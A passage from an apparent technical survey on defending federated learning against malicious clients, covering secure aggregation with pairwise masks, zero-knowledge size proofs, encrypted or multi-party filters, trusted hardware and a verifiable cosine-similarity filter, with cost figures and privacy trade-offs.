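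Suppose clients A, B and C have the values 3, 5 and 4 for one parameter. Everyone calculates modulo 100, so results wrap round from 99 to 0. Each pair of clients secretly agrees on a random mask: 62 for A and B, 17 for A and C, and 88 for B and C. In each pair, the first client adds the mask to its value and the second subtracts it from its own.

| Client | True value | Calculation | Number sent |
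|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 3 + 62 + 17 | 82 |
| B | 5 | 5 − 62 + 88 | 31 |
| C | 4 | 4 − 17 − 88 | 99 |

The three numbers add up to 212, which is 12 modulo 100, the correct sum. The server cannot work out the individual values, because other values, such as 10, 1 and 1, would have produced the same three numbers with masks of 50, 22 and 80.

Now suppose C is malicious and uses 40 instead of 4. It sends 35, and the sum becomes 48. The server may notice that the sum is too high, but it cannot tell from 82, 31 and 35 who is responsible. k-means would group B with C and single out A, which is honest.

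Phones often lose their connection, which would leave some masks uncancelled. Clients therefore give each other shares of their secret keys, so that enough of them together can help the server remove a missing client's masks. Each client also adds a private mask because, as *LightSecAgg* (2021) explains, the server could otherwise read the update of a client that was only late.

With 1,000 clients and 100,000 values each, the protocol took a client 1.7 seconds and the server 4.9 seconds. When 30% of clients dropped out, the server's time rose to almost seven minutes. A later version, SecAgg+, has each client share masks with only a few others. According to *DisAgg* (2026), this reduces the server's total communication from the order of $n^2$ to $n \log n$.

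### The confidentiality objection

Bagdasaryan and colleagues object that AUROR is incompatible with federated learning because clustering the updates breaks their confidentiality. Under secure aggregation, a server cannot find anomalies in individual updates unless the protocol itself checks for them, and they call doing this securely and efficiently a difficult open problem. They raise the same objection to Krum. Krum also makes one client's model the new shared model, so anyone who receives it may be able to reconstruct part of that client's data.

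This objection applies to combining AUROR with secure aggregation, which Shen and colleagues did not try to do. They assumed an "honest-but-curious" server, which follows the procedure but tries to learn about users from what it receives. Clients add noise to their gradients, but the server still sees each noisy gradient separately. AUROR works only if the noise is small enough for honest and malicious clients to form separate groups.

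Shen and colleagues overstate the privacy protection when they say that the server cannot infer information about the original data. The noise can hide whether a particular scan was in a clinic's data. But if the server can still detect that three clinics differ from seven hospitals on the bias for a rare disease, it can also estimate how common the disease is among the clinics' scans. Enough noise to prevent that estimate would also prevent AUROR from distinguishing the two groups.

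### Proving that an update is small

Secure aggregation leaves the server unable to tell whether a client has, for example, doubled its real values. A client can rule this out with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues (2021), in *RoFL*, use such proofs to enforce a size limit:

1. The client sends a commitment to each parameter. Like a sealed envelope, it hides the value and prevents the client from changing it later.
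2. The client proves that the hidden values obey the limit, which can apply to each parameter or to the length of the whole update.
3. The server rejects clients whose proofs fail and combines the other commitments.

The server can combine commitments without opening them because they have the form $g^x h^r$, where $x$ is the value, $r$ is a random mask, and $g$ and $h$ are public. Multiplying two of them gives

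$$g^{x} h^{r} \cdot g^{y} h^{s} = g^{x+y} h^{r+s},$$

a commitment to the sum. For a limit on length, the client must also prove that each parameter is within a certain range. Otherwise a large value could wrap round when squared. Modulo 100, for example, the square of 10 is 0.

A limit on the length of updates works against attackers that rely on enlarging them. In Lycklama and colleagues' tests, a single client planted a backdoor in one round by multiplying its update by 30 or 100. The limit prevented this, even when the attacker adapted to it. It also stopped a client that attacked common kinds of image in every round, and accuracy hardly fell. It did less against backdoors on rare inputs, such as sevens written in the European style, because few honest clients have examples that would correct the model.

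Like clipping, a size limit lets honest clients with unusual data keep some influence, because they can shrink their updates to fit.

However, the proofs require a lot of computation and data transfer. With 262,000 parameters, proving that an update was within the length limit took 157 seconds on a powerful computer and 514 seconds on a weaker one. The server needed about 20 seconds to check each client, and each client sent 75 MB, 72 times as much as without protection. At that rate, a client that updated all the parameters of a 7-billion-parameter language model would send about 2 terabytes per round.

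If the limit applies to each parameter separately, the server can save time by checking a random sample of parameters after the clients have committed to their values. Sampling reduced the powerful computer's time from 154 to 9 seconds. With sampling, training an image classifier with 273,000 parameters took six times as long as with secure aggregation alone, and clients sent more than 20 times as much data.

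Lycklama and colleagues assume that a successful attack must break the limit on at least 0.5% of parameters, and they accept a one in 100 million chance of missing it. The server would then have to check about 3,600 parameters in a model with 100,000. An attacker that broke the limit on only 64 parameters would escape detection about 9% of the time, and one that broke it on a single parameter would escape 96% of the time.

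Malicious clients can also sabotage the protocol by using inconsistent masks. RoFL detects this but has to abandon the round. In *Armadillo*, Ma, Karthikeyan and colleagues (2025) designed a protocol that still gives the server a valid sum. It takes three exchanges between server and clients, whereas an earlier protocol takes 9 to 13 with about 1,000 clients, but it requires about 1.6 times as much computation from each client. They chose its parameters on the assumption that at most 5% of clients are malicious.

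EIFFeL, another system, allows more general checks on each update. These could include FLTrust's test, since the server could publish its own update and ask each client to prove that the client's update points in a similar direction. But *ByzSFL* (2025) notes that EIFFeL's communication grows with the square of the number of clients.

### Comparing updates that stay hidden

AUROR, Krum and FLAME must compare clients with each other, so a separate proof from each client is not enough. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues, 2026) lists several systems that compare hidden updates. ShieldFL calculates cosine similarities on encrypted updates. BREA and ByzSecAgg make selections like Multi-Krum's using multi-party computation, in which several parties calculate a result together without seeing each other's inputs.

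Comparisons are slow in such systems. An ordinary program can stop as soon as it has found the larger of two numbers, but here stopping early would reveal something about the hidden numbers, so the program has to do the maximum amount of work every time. The amount of computation also depends on the filter. With 100 clients and a million parameters, Krum compares 4,950 pairs of updates, which takes about 5 billion multiplications on hidden numbers. Comparing each client's update with one reference takes 100 million.

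Using several servers reduces the overhead of checks. A client can split the value 3 into the random-looking shares 62 and 41, which add up to 3 modulo 100, and send one to each of two servers. Neither server can read the value alone, but together they can check it. *PINE* (2023) reports that checking the length of updates split in this way adds 22% to communication for short updates and 0.13% for long ones. *DSFL* (2025) also uses two servers. However, servers that collude can read every update.

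The filter's result can leak information too. If a server learns the sum of all ten updates and then the sum of the nine that passed, it can subtract the second from the first to recover the rejected update. If that update came from an honest clinic whose update was merely unusual, the clinic would lose its privacy as well as its influence on the model.

Trusted hardware avoids the slow calculations. Some processors have a protected area whose memory the computer's owner cannot read. Clients send encrypted updates to a program in this area, and the program decrypts them and can run any filter, including AUROR. SEAR and *DIST-FL* (2026) use this approach. Clients have to trust the chip's maker and the program instead of the server's operator, and the program must not release two sums that differ by one client, because subtracting them would reveal that client's update.

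### Screening the averages of small groups

A server can also run secure aggregation separately in small groups of clients and compare the groups' averages. The scheme by Zhao, Hu and colleagues suits this approach because other clients test averages of several updates, so nobody has to see an individual update.

Larger groups give more privacy but hide attackers better. Suppose honest values vary with standard deviation $\sigma$ and an attacker's value is $5\sigma$ away from their average. In a group of $k$ clients, the attacker moves the average by $5\sigma/k$, while the averages of honest groups vary by $\sigma/\sqrt{k}$. The attacker's group therefore stands out by

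$$\frac{5\sigma/k}{\sigma/\sqrt{k}} = \frac{5}{\sqrt{k}}$$

standard deviations. This is 2.5 for groups of four, but only 1 for groups of 25. An honest client with equally unusual data would have the same effect.

### A filter that outsiders can check

Lesaignoux and colleagues' own scheme addresses a different risk, that the server itself cheats. For example, a dishonest server could ignore a hospital's update and claim that the filter had rejected it. Their scheme requires the server to prove to clients and outside auditors that it applied the filter correctly, but the server still reads every update, so the scheme does not resolve the conflict with secure aggregation.

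A round works as follows:

1. Each client scales its update $w_i$ to length 1. It sends the scaled update and the original length to the server, and publishes commitments to both on a public board from which nobody can delete entries.
2. The server adds up the scaled updates to get a reference $\bar{w}$ and calculates each client's cosine similarity to it.
3. It keeps the clients whose similarity is at least a fixed threshold $T$, restores their updates to their original lengths and averages them.
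4. It publishes the result with proofs that the similarities, the decisions and the average are correct.

The filter is simple because sorting and clustering are expensive to prove. To avoid square roots and division, the server proves that

$$(\bar{w} \cdot w_i)^2 \ge T^2\, \lVert \bar{w} \rVert^2 \quad\text{and}\quad \bar{w} \cdot w_i \ge 0,$$

which is the same test because $w_i$ has length 1.

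Clients must trust the server to keep their updates confidential, but they don't need to trust it to calculate honestly. They also need a reliable public board and a registration system that stops anyone from submitting twice. At most half of the clients may be malicious. If the server might collude with a client, each client must also prove that it scaled its update correctly.

Lesaignoux and colleagues tested the filter on handwriting, artificial data and tweets, with 10% to 40% of clients malicious. Across six kinds of attack, its accuracy was on average 2.7 percentage points lower than plain averaging achieved without an attack. The gap was 2.8 points for median aggregation, 4.1 for Krum and 1.8 for FLAegis, the more complex filter on which they based theirs. They did not test backdoors.

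One detection result is hard to explain. In the Mimic attack, malicious clients copy an honest client's update, yet the filter reportedly classified every client correctly on the handwriting data. A copy has the same similarity as the original, so the filter should accept or reject both. It could classify both correctly only if the copies differed from the update the honest client sent in the same round.

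A fixed threshold can also reject honest clients. The timing tests used a threshold of 0.903, which excludes any update more than about 25 degrees from the reference. In the clinic example, the three clinics' changes to the final-layer biases point directly opposite the hospitals', so on the biases alone the filter would reject all three. The proofs hide which clients the server rejected, even from the clients themselves, to make it harder for attackers to learn the threshold. A clinic could therefore be sure that the server had followed the rule but could not find out that the rule had excluded it.

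The next table gives the estimated time for one round.

| Clients | Parameters | Creating the proofs | Checking the proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100,000 | 108 seconds | 9 seconds |
| 100 | 1,000,000 | 147 seconds | 86 seconds |
| 1,000 | 100,000 | 359 seconds | 84 seconds |
| 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,803 seconds | 842 seconds |

In Lesaignoux and colleagues' measurements, the time grew in proportion to both the number of clients and the number of parameters, so the estimates for creating proofs for large models may be too low. Checking that clients scaled their updates correctly would add 28 minutes in the largest case. Storage is also a problem because every client publishes a commitment for every parameter. Each commitment takes about 33 bytes, so 100 clients with a million parameters each would publish 3.3 GB per round. Lesaignoux and colleagues consider this much time and storage acceptable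 for hospitals that train a model on medical scans, where collecting the data takes much longer than a round.

### What operators disclose

Operators seem to prefer a single server, which rules out the more efficient checks that need two. Ma and colleagues write that industry has consistently relied on one server. Companies told Lycklama and colleagues that they had struggled to set up independent servers, even with an outside non-profit running one.

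In their 2017 paper, Bonawitz and colleagues describe no filter for individual updates. They say their protocol does not check whether clients' inputs are well formed, and leave this problem to future work. The paper describes a prototype, so it does not show what Google uses today.

As a fallback, Bonawitz and colleagues suggest checking the sum of the clients' updates. If it is obviously wrong, the server can discard it and repeat the round with different clients. This works only if attackers are rare. With 100 clients per round, 37% of rounds would have no attackers if 1% of all clients were malicious, compared with about one round in 38,000 if 10% were. The check also misses subtler attacks, and Bonawitz and colleagues acknowledge that a client that doubled its real values would be hard to detect.
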